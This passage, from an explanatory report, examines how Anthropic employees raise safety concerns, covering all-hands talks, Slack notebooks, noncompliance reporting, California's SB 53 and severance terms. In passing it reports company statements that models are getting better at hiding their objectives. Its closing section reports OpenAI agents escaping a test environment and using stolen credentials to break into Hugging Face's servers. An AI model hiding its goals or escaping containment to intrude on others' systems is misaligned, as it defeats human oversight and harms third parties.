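# Speaking up at Anthropic: internal communication and what insiders say about its safety culture

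## What would show that safety concerns can be raised at Anthropic?

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. It develops the Claude AI models and sells access to them. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, led by the siblings Dario Amodei, now chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, now president. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026.

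Anthropic's leaders call its culture "safety-first", and the company says employees can report dangers without fear of retaliation. Current and former employees have given conflicting accounts of how far this is true. Judging between these accounts requires some idea of what would count as evidence.

### The founding

Several former employees told the reporter Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the founders left OpenAI mainly because they felt its leaders did not take AI safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some of them added that Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also had personal conflicts.

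Amodei's own account of leaving OpenAI is mainly about trust. He led the work on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, but came to see that people above him made the key decisions on governance, safety studies and releases. He doubted that those people were sincere, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure*. In a June 2026 Bloomberg interview, reported by Business Today (2026), he said there was no point in arguing with someone whose vision he did not share and whom he did not trust.

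Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal, whose account To Vima republished in 2026, also found quarrels over power and credit. Amodei felt that Altman played down his contributions. When Altman asked him to stay in late 2020, Amodei replied that he would do so only if he reported directly to the board. These motives are compatible, and the people involved may not be able to separate them. In every version, the founders were insiders who objected, did not get what they asked for, and left.

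### Why objections from staff matter

In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

Anthropic says it builds the technology anyway because abstaining could make matters worse. It argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Some people in the field reject this argument outright. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic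 the company most likely to get everyone killed. Even if the argument is sound, it works only if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals when care puts it at a disadvantage. One way to find out is to look at what happens when an employee says that a particular model or plan is too dangerous.

Employees are also well placed to see trouble early, since an engineer who reads an odd log may notice something that the standard tests miss. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which applies the methods of older high-risk industries to AI, points out that people at AI developers may discover new risks by accident and need to be able to report them safely. Problems are becoming harder to detect at Anthropic, where Claude writes a large and rising share of the code and does more and more of the research, including research on safety. Nolan reported that the company told investors its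 models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that this may reduce its ability to measure their alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend).

Meanwhile the company has strong reasons to keep going. Amodei said in February 2026 that it was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", and that its safety work made this harder (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*). The remark is partly self-praise, since he added that he thinks Anthropic does more on safety than other companies, but the admission of pressure is more informative. Anthropic also acknowledges in its Responsible Scaling Policy that safety work can conflict with immediate competitive and commercial priorities.

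### Who makes the decisions

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. It first took effect in September 2023. Since a rewrite in February 2026, it has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to do alone.

Under the RSP, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it assesses the danger its models pose, describes its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, notes that these reports go further than system cards, the safety documents that accompany individual models, because they include the company's reasons for going ahead.

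The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, make the final decision on a risk report and on any plans that depend on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report if the case for proceeding relies heavily on the risks that other developers already create. The public gets a redacted version, but at least 200 employees get the full text. Anthropic explicitly counts on these employees, noting in the policy that they will be able to speak up if they think the redactions hide too much.

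Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose, which its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives as the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. For that reason it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees by design have no financial interest in the company and can generally elect a majority of its board. The founders control 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust.

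So a small number of people decide, and a much larger number know enough to disagree with them.

### Safety culture and three tests

Safety culture means the shared habits that determine whether people in an organisation notice, report and act on danger. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees reactors, defines it in its 2011 *Safety Culture Policy Statement* as the core values and behaviours that result when leaders and individuals jointly commit to putting safety above competing goals. The statement also lists nine traits of such a culture.

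Two of the nine traits are especially useful here. One is an environment in which personnel feel free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation, intimidation, harassment or discrimination. The other is that the organisation promptly identifies possible safety problems, evaluates them fully and corrects them in proportion to their significance. By the time the NRC listed these as separate traits, it had responded to different kinds of problems at two nuclear plants. In 1996 it issued a policy on the freedom to raise concerns, after workers at Millstone suffered retaliation for whistleblowing. Some years later, damage to the reactor vessel head at Davis-Besse led it to change its inspections to better detect weaknesses in safety culture.

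Another definition from the nuclear industry, in ISHN's *Defining a safety-conscious work environment*, adds that the person who raised the concern should get timely feedback on it.

These ideas can be turned into three tests:

- **Raised:** an employee can state the concern.
- **Heard:** someone with authority gives the employee a reasoned answer.
- **Acted on:** the concern changes a decision.

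A concern can pass the first two tests and fail the third, as in this invented example. An engineer finds that a tool for monitoring an AI model misses about one in five of the actions it should flag. The company plans to release the model in nine days. She posts her finding where several hundred colleagues can read it, and nobody punishes her or tells her to take it down, so the concern passes the first test. It passes the second the next morning, when the executive responsible for the release writes back. He agrees that the gap is real, but he thinks the missed actions are minor, and he attaches figures showing that a second filter catches most of them. The concern fails the third test because the company releases the model on schedule with the monitoring tool unchanged.

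The engineer could now truthfully tell a reporter that she can say what she likes at work, and a colleague who watched the same events could truthfully say that objecting makes no difference. A reader who didn't distinguish whether people can object from whether objecting has any effect would think one of them was lying.

The company may have done nothing wrong. The executive may have been right about the second filter, and a company that gave way to every objection would release nothing and probably be no safer. One failure on the third test is therefore weak evidence, while a long run of well-founded objections that never changed a release or a policy would be much stronger evidence.

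Silence is harder to interpret. If no one at a company objects, the staff may have no objections, or they may have learned not to bother raising them.

### Five kinds of evidence

Almost everything that outsiders know about dissent inside Anthropic comes from five kinds of source, and each has a characteristic blind spot.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
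| Company descriptions | Which routes exist on paper and what leaders promise | Whether anyone uses the routes, and what happens next |
| Signed statements by serving staff | What a named person inside the company will say in public | What colleagues who keep quiet think |
| Signed statements by former staff | What a named person saw, and often why they left | What has changed since, and whether those who stayed agree |
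| Anonymous sources | Things that people will say only without their names attached | Who is speaking and how close they were to events |
| Leaked or court-disclosed documents | What people wrote at the time, usually for colleagues | How typical the document is, and what else people said |

Anthropic's descriptions of itself are the easiest evidence to find and to overrate. Its *Voluntary Commitments* lists an emergency alert system, a general forum for safety concerns and an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of the RSP. Amodei has said that he spends a third of his time, maybe 40%, making sure the culture is good (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Both statements may be accurate, but they describe effort and intention, and a company with a bad culture could make them too.

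Outside studies of such documents have the same limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria taken from established risk management. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%. But the study graded only texts, and it lists as a limitation that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice. Practice could also be better than the score suggests, since a company may have good habits that it never wrote down.

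Company statements that admit failures deserve more credit, because a company gains little by inventing failures. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) listed several ways in which it had fallen short of the letter of the RSP during the policy's first year. For example, it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. The list is probably accurate, though it may be incomplete. Anthropic's judgement that the lapses posed minimal risk deserves less credit, because the company was assessing itself. Anthropic attributes the findings to its own review, so they are evidence that it checks its work, but they do not show whether any employee had complained.

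Testimony is easier to check when people give their names. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026 over safety concerns, spoke publicly, so former colleagues could dispute what he said and readers could find out what job he had held. The claim in Nolan's article that Anthropic has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew rests on five anonymous sources, three former employees and two people familiar with the company. Readers can't tell whether the five worked in different departments or heard the same story from the same person. But people with jobs or shares to lose may be willing to talk only anonymously.

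Leaked documents don't depend on anyone's memory, but they may be unrepresentative because someone chose what to leak. The Wall Street Journal account in To Vima quotes a post on Slack, the company's messaging system, in which Amodei, the chief executive, called OpenAI "mendacious". The post is good evidence that he writes bluntly, but it doesn't show how he responds when an employee writes bluntly to him.

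The three tests also need different amounts of evidence. If someone signed a public criticism and still worked at Anthropic a year later, that would be fairly good evidence that staff can raise concerns, at least for people in that person's position. To show that leaders heard a concern, we would need the reply as well as the complaint, and most replies are in internal messages that outsiders see only by accident or by court order.

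The third test requires the most evidence: the decision as it stood before the objection, the objection itself, the decision afterwards, and some reason to think that the objection caused the change. The last is needed because companies also postpone releases over software bugs or a shortage of computing power. The claim that Anthropic ignores its staff requires similar evidence, including a dated objection, a decision that went ahead anyway, and some grounds for thinking that the objection had merit.

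## How do staff and leaders talk to each other inside the company?

Everyday debate at Anthropic happens mainly in the talks Dario Amodei gives to the whole company about twice a month and on Slack, where employees and executives write to one another in channels that colleagues can read.

### The Dario Vision Quest

Staff call the talk the Dario Vision Quest, or DVQ. Amodei described it to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. He said he had tried to fight the name because it made him sound as if he were going off to smoke peyote, but staff kept using it.

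Amodei writes a document of three or four pages and speaks for an hour about three or four topics, which may include the models the company is producing, its products, the rest of the industry or geopolitics. He tells staff what he and the other leaders think, then answers questions. A large fraction of the company attends, in person or by video. Stephanie Palazzolo, in The Information's *The Cult of Anthropic*, described the talks as monthly. The schedule may have changed, but Amodei gives the talks himself, so his own figure for how often they happen is probably right for early 2026.

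Amodei said he wants a reputation for telling the company the truth, acknowledging problems and avoiding "corpo speak", by which he means the defensive language that companies often need in public. He also gives the talks because, with 2,500 employees at the time, he could no longer get involved in every model and product or explain the strategy to people one by one. He thinks direct contact achieves something that passing messages down six levels can't easily do. He estimates that he spends a third to 40% of his time on culture, including these talks.

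Amodei's description of the DVQ format is probably accurate, since thousands of employees would know if it weren't. Outsiders can less easily judge whether he is as frank as he says. The DVQ is also mainly a way for leaders to talk to staff. If Amodei spent half an hour on questions, at three minutes each, he would answer ten people, out of 2,500 employees then and more than 5,000 now. Most employees with a worry about a particular model would need another way to raise it.

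### Notebooks and Slack

Amol Avasare, Anthropic's head of growth, told Lenny Rachitsky of Lenny's Newsletter in April 2026 that everyone at the company has a "notebook", a personal Slack channel that works rather like an internal Twitter feed. Kevin Meyer writes in *Mission as Management* that "many" employees keep one. Both may be right if everyone can have a notebook but some people hardly use theirs.

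People post what they are working on, what is going well, their hopes and fears, and sometimes things meant to provoke. Colleagues in other departments can join the channel and reply. Avasare said anyone could follow the notebooks of people in research and learn whatever they wanted. But only some employees receive the full text of a risk report.

Avasare also said that the company encourages people to "just argue with Dario". In his example, an employee disagreed with something Amodei said at an all-hands meeting and wrote in Amodei's notebook channel, in front of colleagues, that they hadn't appreciated how he had put it. A big debate followed.

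This is decent evidence that employees can raise an objection with the chief executive in public. It is less useful for the other two tests, because Avasare did not say what the remark was about, whether Amodei replied or whether anything changed. The complaint also seems to have been partly about Amodei's wording, which is easier to object to than a launch.

Employees use notebooks to challenge their leaders, but Avasare said leaders also use them to "scale" their beliefs across a growing organisation. He had recently posted in his own notebook about being comfortable leaving money on the table, and new engineers on his team learned from the post that Anthropic works differently from what they had known before. Without such posts, he said, the arrival of so many new people can lead to "drift" in strategy.

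Amodei writes a great deal in his own channel. He told Patel that he often responds there to things he has noticed in the company, employees' questions, or worries raised in internal surveys. The surveys matter for the second test because the chief executive can answer a widely shared worry in writing without any one employee having to start a public argument. Founded's *Inside the $380 billion AI lab, hard decisions are discussed openly* reports that employees say his long posts about strategy and trade-offs invite equally long replies. These exchanges form an archive of the company's internal debates.

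Claude can now search much of what staff write. In *Claude Fable, Claude Tag, and Anthropic's Culture* (Wu, Shihipar and Willison, 2026), Cat Wu, head of product for Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, recommends that teams work in public company channels. One reason is that Claude Tag, a version of Claude that operates inside Slack, can search those channels to answer questions. Her colleague Thariq Shihipar adds that people give Claude better instructions when others can see them. According to the summary of his interview in Lenny's Newsletter's *Head of Growth (Anthropic)*, Avasare uses Cowork, another Claude product, to detect misalignment between teams in Slack.

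This could help someone who has noticed a danger. If an engineer mentions a faulty monitoring tool in a public channel, a colleague can find the remark months later by asking Claude. But a manager could also ask Claude for every complaint a particular person has made. Neither Wu nor Avasare describes anyone doing this, though an employee who thinks of it may write less.

Frank writing can also leak, which gives Amodei a reason to be more guarded. In March 2026 Fortune reported that he had apologised for a leaked memo in which he called OpenAI staff "gullible".

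### Decisions by momentum

In *The Anthropic Hive Mind* (February 2026), Steve Yegge, a software engineer who used to work at Amazon and Google, tries to describe how this talk turns into decisions. He drew on long conversations over four months with nearly 40 people at Anthropic, from co-founders to members of the sales, research and product teams.

Employees compared the company to improvisational theatre, where performers say "Yes, and…" and build on each other's ideas. Someone builds a prototype, and colleagues try it out and reshape it. Yegge wrote that if it's good, they all more or less realise it at once. He concluded that there is "no central decision-making authority". From what he heard, the company plans no more than 90 days ahead and launched Cowork ten days after someone first had the idea.

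Yegge admires this way of working and thinks other companies will have to copy it, but he reported that people who upset the balance get pushed gently to the edges, "and maybe beyond". An early employee said the culture requires "the death of the ego". Yegge also found it hard to get staff to talk. He thinks they all know they will become enormously rich if they keep their heads down and stay quiet.

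Yegge told readers not to read too much into the essay, which he called "just hunches". He has friends at the company, and he did not explain how he met the others. His unflattering observations deserve more weight than his praise, because they weaken the case he was making. Sutter, in *The hive mind has a scaling ceiling*, agrees that Yegge described something real but argues that this kind of organisation reliably breaks because it takes no account of the psychology of the people in it.

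Yegge's claim about central authority was probably about how product ideas succeed or fail. It can't hold for the most serious safety decisions, since Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on risk reports. Amodei also overrules people on other matters. The Information's *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic's Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley* reports that earlier in 2026 he rejected a director's suggestion for a public charm offensive about the benefits of AI.

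Product decisions can still affect safety, and "Yes, and…" is an awkward rule for someone who wants to say "no" or "not yet". The pace makes objecting harder, because if a product launches ten days after the idea, an objector has at most ten days to notice the problem, gather evidence and persuade people. She may also not know whom to persuade if many people shape the decision.

Amodei worries about speed too. He told Patel that one of the company's most consequential decisions might turn out to be one where somebody came into his office with half a page and gave him two minutes to choose between A and B. In his example, he picks B because he has to eat lunch. He was partly joking, but a decision made that way would leave no time for anyone to argue about it in a notebook.

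### Flat titles and the Time profile

Time magazine published a cover story about Anthropic in 2026. Booth says in *Behind my first TIME cover* that he reported it with his colleague Billy Perrigo. Meyer draws on the story in his essay on what other companies could learn from Anthropic, but he does not always make clear which details come from Time.

Meyer writes that every technical employee has the same title, Member of Technical Staff, whether they joined last week or helped found the company. He takes this to mean that authority comes from the quality of a person's argument, but that is too strong, because Amodei can overrule a new hire whatever their titles are. A shared title may make argument easier, since a newcomer may not know that the person she is contradicting is senior. It may also make it harder for her to tell who has the power to fix a problem.

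The media newsletter Breaker wrote that Time had "unparalleled access", and reporters who depend on a company for access have a reason to be kind to it. Time's owner, Marc Benioff, also runs Salesforce, an investor in Anthropic, as Time disclosed in a piece that Longterm Wiki catalogues. Even so, employees told the magazine some unflattering things. The leader of Anthropic's societal impacts team, speaking about job losses caused by AI, said, "It feels like we might be speaking out of both sides of our mouths."

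### How much of this is about safety?

Most of these sources work on products. Avasare runs growth, Wu works on product, and much of Yegge's essay is about how software gets built. They also had reasons to be positive. Avasare was representing his employer in public, and Lenny's Newsletter discloses that its host may be an investor in the companies he discusses.

Avasare came closest to discussing safety when he explained how he handles controversial growth experiments, which test whether a change brings in more business. He forbids some whatever their results might be, including any that conflict with AI safety. He allows others that he dislikes, but wants a high return to justify them. The rule on safety is clear, and a growth manager might well be tempted to adopt a looser one, but he gave no example of an experiment it had stopped.

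The societal impacts leader's remark to Time is better evidence of candour about harm, because a serving employee suggested on the record that the company's message was inconsistent. Meyer also quotes Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, who compared the company's situation to driving along a cliff road where a mistake is fatal. "Now we're driving at 75 instead of 25," he said. But people in such posts have more standing than a junior engineer, and being able to speak to a magazine about AI in general doesn't mean they can stop a particular release.

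Some of the candour about products probably carries over to safety. An engineer who has seen a colleague contradict Amodei over an all-hands remark without suffering for it is likely to find it easier to contradict him about a danger. But safety objections often have greater consequences, since they can delay a launch that hundreds of colleagues have worked on and reduce the value of everyone's shares. Some also don't belong in a notebook that thousands of people could read. For example, an engineer who discovers how to get past the safeguards against biological weapons can't responsibly post the method there.

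### Early warning or agreement

The best argument for Anthropic's open style is that people hear bad news quickly. In a more conventional company, an engineer takes a worry to her manager, who may soften it or not pass it on because his own project is at stake. At Anthropic she can post it where people on other teams will see it, including some who know more about the subject than her manager does. They can tell her the same day if she is mistaken, and if she is right, colleagues will see any executive who ignores her.

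People also have less reason to hide bad news if they aren't competing with colleagues for control of work. Yegge thinks Anthropic has so much work that nobody needs to fight over it. Daniel Freeman came from Google and now works on Anthropic's red team, which attacks the company's own models to find weaknesses. He described rival companies as collections of fiefs "low-key at war with each other" and said he had never felt that at Anthropic.

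The opposing worry is that staff hear an admired founder's reasoning so often that they come to share it. Amodei chooses the topics and speaks first. An employee who attends every DVQ hears him explain his thinking for about 26 hours a year. Palazzolo reported that some researchers call Anthropic's workforce "cultish", but she did not name the researchers, who may work for competitors.

Hiring may do more than the talks to produce agreement. Every candidate has a culture interview, and Meyer cites a sample question from the Time profile, in which candidates are asked whether they would accept their shares becoming worthless if the company held models back because it could not be sure they were safe. In Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026), a candidate who had said they would be unhappy if the stock went to zero recalled that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that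 answer". Two former employees told Axios that the question was not previously part of the process, but posts on the anonymous workplace site Blind indicate that candidates were getting it by 2025. Anthropic has roughly doubled in size since February 2026, so a large share of its current staff may have faced some version of the question.

The question probably favours people who care about safety, or who can sound as if they do. Those who care may raise more objections, because they will notice more problems. But in the question, the company decides to hold a model back and the employee only has to accept the loss. A candidate could answer well without revealing what she would do if Anthropic decided to release a model she thought was dangerous.

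Amodei told Patel that everyone at Anthropic is "on the same page about the mission" and debates how best to accomplish it. If he is right, open argument should work well for mistakes that one person can spot and others can check, such as a broken filter or a misleading chart, but probably less well for a mistake that nearly everyone shares. Anthropic's strategy depends on the belief that it can build dangerous technology more safely than its competitors would. If that belief is wrong, staff are unlikely to learn this from the notebooks, because people who reject it are less likely to apply, pass the interview or stay.

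Public argument also suits some people better than others. In *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) compares Amodei's approach to the "radical transparency" of Ray Dalio, founder of the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, who encourages employees to criticise even senior colleagues openly. Some critics of Dalio's method say it could make employees more closed off. An Anthropic engineer who dislikes arguing in public might keep quiet about a half-formed worry that she would have shared in a private conversation. The channels that Amodei and Avasare describe also depend on habit and goodwill. Amodei answers employees because he thinks it is good for the company, and they have no particular right to a reply.

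## What formal routes exist for reporting a safety concern, and what protects the person who uses them?

Anthropic employees can formally tell the company that it may have broken its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) by filing a noncompliance report. A researcher might file one if, for example, she discovered that the company had begun using a new model internally without a safeguard that she believes the RSP requires. She could post about it on Slack instead, but the post might expose a weakness that most of her colleagues shouldn't know about, and nobody would have to answer it.

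### What happens to a report

Under version 3.4 of the RSP, dated July 2026, the researcher can sign her report or send it anonymously. Anthropic promises her a choice of recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not work under that officer. The company must investigate promptly, record the report and the findings, and take proportionate corrective action if the report proves right. The policy doesn't name an investigator, but it lists receiving and addressing these reports among the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties.

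The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company could not substantiate. If Anthropic itself concludes that a report is true and involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, and it may also tell the public. If the investigator wrongly dismisses the researcher's report, the board might not hear about it for three months, by which time the model could be on sale.

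Anthropic does not promise to pass noncompliance reports to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It must brief the trustees regularly on matters related to its risk reports, and since April 2026 they can demand an outside review of a risk report. A trustee who learned of the skipped safeguard could therefore act on it, but might have to hear about it from a director or an employee.

The company also promises to protect people from retaliation for reporting, but it does not promise in the RSP to tell them what it found. The researcher could therefore raise her concern, which passes the first of the three tests, and never learn whether it passed the second.

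### Complaints about the people in charge

The Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop and release models and makes judgement calls on what the policy means. If the company skipped the safeguard with that officer's approval, he would be the most obvious person to receive the researcher's report, but he would be reviewing his own decision. To address this, Anthropic requires that at least one recipient of a report about the officer's conduct be a member of the board.

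The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) identifies Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, as the Responsible Scaling Officer in December 2025. Complaints about him went to the president, Daniela Amodei, who sits on the board but is also the chief executive's sister. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly approve risk reports. The current rule would still allow complaints about the officer to go to her, because any director can receive them. There is no equivalent rule for complaints about the chief executive.

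### One employee tries the system

In 2024 an Anthropic employee explained in a public online discussion how he would report a breach of the RSP, trying the steps as he wrote. He didn't remember the address of the reporting page, so he searched the company's internal short links until he found it, and added a few alternative names so that others could find it more easily. The link led to a two-page policy, which linked to a reporting platform run by an outside company. He could open the platform from a personal device or after leaving Anthropic.

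On the platform, an employee describes the concern, optionally attaches documents, and receives a random password. She can log in with it later to add information and exchange messages with whoever is handling the report. By default the report went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Sam McCandlish, another founder. An employee who didn't trust him could send it to the board instead, where Daniela Amodei was responsible for such reports.

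However, the employee first said that in practice he would just post in whichever Slack channel seemed most suitable, usually a public one. For compartmentalised work, which the company restricts to people who need to know about it, he might use a private channel or message the team's leader. He said people occasionally did this when they "just wanted to check" something, and he was very confident that colleagues would welcome more serious reports too.

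This is good evidence that the system existed and worked at least as far as the text box, where he stopped because he didn't want to submit a nuisance report. His account of searching for the link is also believable, because it slightly embarrasses the company. His preference for Slack is harder to interpret. It may mean that people at Anthropic trust one another enough to do without the formal route. But someone who is happy to discuss the company under scrutiny from strangers is not the kind of person who most needs an anonymous channel, and a new employee whose manager skipped the safeguard may not share his confidence.

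He also conceded that even an unsigned report identifies its writer if only one person could have known about the problem. Better software can't fix this, and he said there wasn't much the company could do about it beyond its promise not to retaliate. Compartmentalisation makes this worse, because fewer people could have written any given report about the most sensitive work.

Another participant wanted to be able to complain to a director other than Dario or Daniela Amodei. The employee thought this made sense and said he would suggest it.

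### What has changed since then

An RSP from before the 2026 rewrite included a process for staff to notify the Responsible Scaling Officer anonymously. The current policy gives them more choice about who receives a report. In February 2026 Anthropic also updated its separate policy on noncompliance reporting, which it published in March. Anthropic says the update expanded the reporting channels and added a way for employees to make informal inquiries about possible violations. That should help employees who only want to ask whether a rule applies, without accusing anyone of breaking it.

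The rewrite of the RSP probably reduced what counts as a violation. Earlier versions defined "AI Safety Levels" with specific lists of required controls. Anthropic now considers such lists too rigid for future models and prefers to describe the kind of argument a developer should make about the risk. The rewrite also dropped the company's commitments to pause.

If the policy listed controls, the researcher could point to one and show that it is missing. Under the current policy, which has no such list, she might compare what the company does with what it described in its latest risk report. But a gap between the two is not necessarily a breach, because Anthropic allows for its safeguards to change between reports and commits to discussing noteworthy changes in the next one. She would have a stronger complaint if the next report did not mention the missing safeguard.

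If Anthropic follows every procedure and then releases a model that an employee considers far too dangerous, she has no noncompliance to report. The third-party review that the company commissions about once a year wouldn't catch the problem either, since it checks procedures, not whether the decisions were right. The closest fit for her objection is the company's general forum for safety concerns, but Anthropic describes it as a place to suggest improvements, and suggestions are easier to ignore than formal reports.

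Version 3.4 also narrowed internal access to fully unredacted risk reports. Before July 2026, Anthropic had to share them with all staff who had regular clearance. Now it has to share them with at least 200 people, and the rest of the staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some sensitive information needed to be more compartmentalised, especially as the company grew. That reason is plausible, but employees can't notice that a safeguard is missing if the redactions keep them from knowing it was required.

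### What outsiders can check

Anthropic first published its noncompliance policy in December 2025. AIWI called it a partial whistleblowing policy because it covers only suspected breaches of the RSP. Anthropic said that other policies, which it had not published, cover violations of law and other misconduct. At the time, four of the six major AI companies AIWI tracks had published no whistleblowing policy. OpenAI had published one in October 2024.

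AIWI credited Anthropic with being the first to publish its policy without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. That may be a little generous, because AIWI had been campaigning for publication since July, and a California law on internal reporting at AI companies took effect two weeks after Anthropic published. Still, publication lets employees read the policy before they need it and critics look for faults. AIWI, for example, found it unclear what legal basis Anthropic had for describing internal reports about the RSP as legally protected.

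Anthropic has not published regular figures on how many reports it receives or what happens to them. AIWI reported that Anthropic informally shared some information about the system's use during an RSP review with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. AIWI wants companies to publish the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, the rate of retaliation and how satisfied the people who made the reports were. Anthropic has committed to monitoring and reviewing its system, so it may already have some of these numbers.

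A count of zero reports would be hard to interpret, as any absence of complaints is. A handful of reports, each with a short note on how the company settled it, would be much better evidence of whether the system works.

AIWI also cites two figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which runs a whistleblower programme for financial misconduct. In 75% of successful cases in 2021, the whistleblower had first reported internally, and 95% of documented cases of retaliation involved people who had done so. The second figure doesn't show how likely internal reporters are to face retaliation. An employer can't easily punish someone for a report it doesn't know about, so most retaliation would fall on internal reporters even if retaliation were rare.

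### What California law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and Anthropic can't change it the way it can change its own promises. The law's heaviest duties apply to Anthropic, which easily qualifies as a large developer, meaning one that trains the most computationally demanding models and has annual revenue above $500 million.

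A large developer must provide a reasonable internal process for anonymous reports, according to the statutory text on FindLaw. An employee who uses it must believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. The developer must then update her monthly on its investigation. An anonymous reporter can get these updates if the platform lets her log in with a password, as Anthropic's did in 2024.

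The company must give its officers and directors summaries of the reports and responses every quarter, as Greenberg Traurig's *California expands whistleblower retaliation protections for employees in the AI sector* (2025) explains. Employers must also tell staff, including new hires and remote workers, about their rights and get a written acknowledgement from them every year. CEB's legal guide *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California's TFAIA* (2026) advises companies to make the channels confidential and have trained people monitor them.

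The law also bans retaliation, but only against "covered employees", defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes a researcher who works on safeguards but not a salesperson who reads something alarming in a Slack channel. The law protects disclosures to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company who have authority over the employee or can investigate the problem. The list doesn't include journalists or private evaluators.

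The danger must also count as a catastrophic risk. The definition reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) requires a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. An employee may find it hard to show that one missing filter meets that standard.

She may not have to, because the act requires large developers to follow the safety framework they publish under it. If the skipped safeguard appears in that framework, she can report a suspected violation of the act itself. California's older whistleblower law would then help her too, since it applies to employees in general who have reason to believe their employer is breaking a state or federal law, according to a notice from the California Department of Industrial Relations. That law might also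 protect the salesperson.

Federal whistleblower protection specific to AI was still at the proposal stage in August 2026, when Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) discussed it in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. They argue that ordinary whistleblower laws fail AI employees because those laws protect reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worry these employees aren't illegal yet. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. SB 53 therefore appears to remain the most specific protection available to Anthropic's staff.

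### What departing staff may say

A company can also discourage criticism through the contracts people sign when they leave. The best-known case is that of Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who in 2024 refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. By refusing, he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he already owned, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

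Later that year, Anthropic acknowledged that it too had used non-disparagement terms in severance agreements by default. A founder said the terms had never put anyone's vested shares at risk. He said Anthropic was removing them and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. He also regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could say they had signed one. A critic of the company later relayed accounts from former employees who disputed this, saying that the agreements explicitly required secrecy and that Anthropic had rejected at least one objection.

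Before the company admitted this, current employees had said publicly that their contracts contained no such terms. They were probably telling the truth. But as someone pointed out to them, employees don't see severance paperwork until they leave, so reading their contracts wouldn't have told them what it contained.

Anthropic now commits in the RSP not to impose non-disparagement duties that could discourage employees, job candidates or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. Any non-disparagement clause it offers must leave people free to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause exists. Disclosure is important because outsiders can't challenge an agreement they don't know about. The commitment doesn't release anyone from confidentiality duties, though, and a dispute over confidential information can also end a career.

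### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak, who had worked at Anthropic, had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

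OpenAI said it had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. The company told Fortune there was a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

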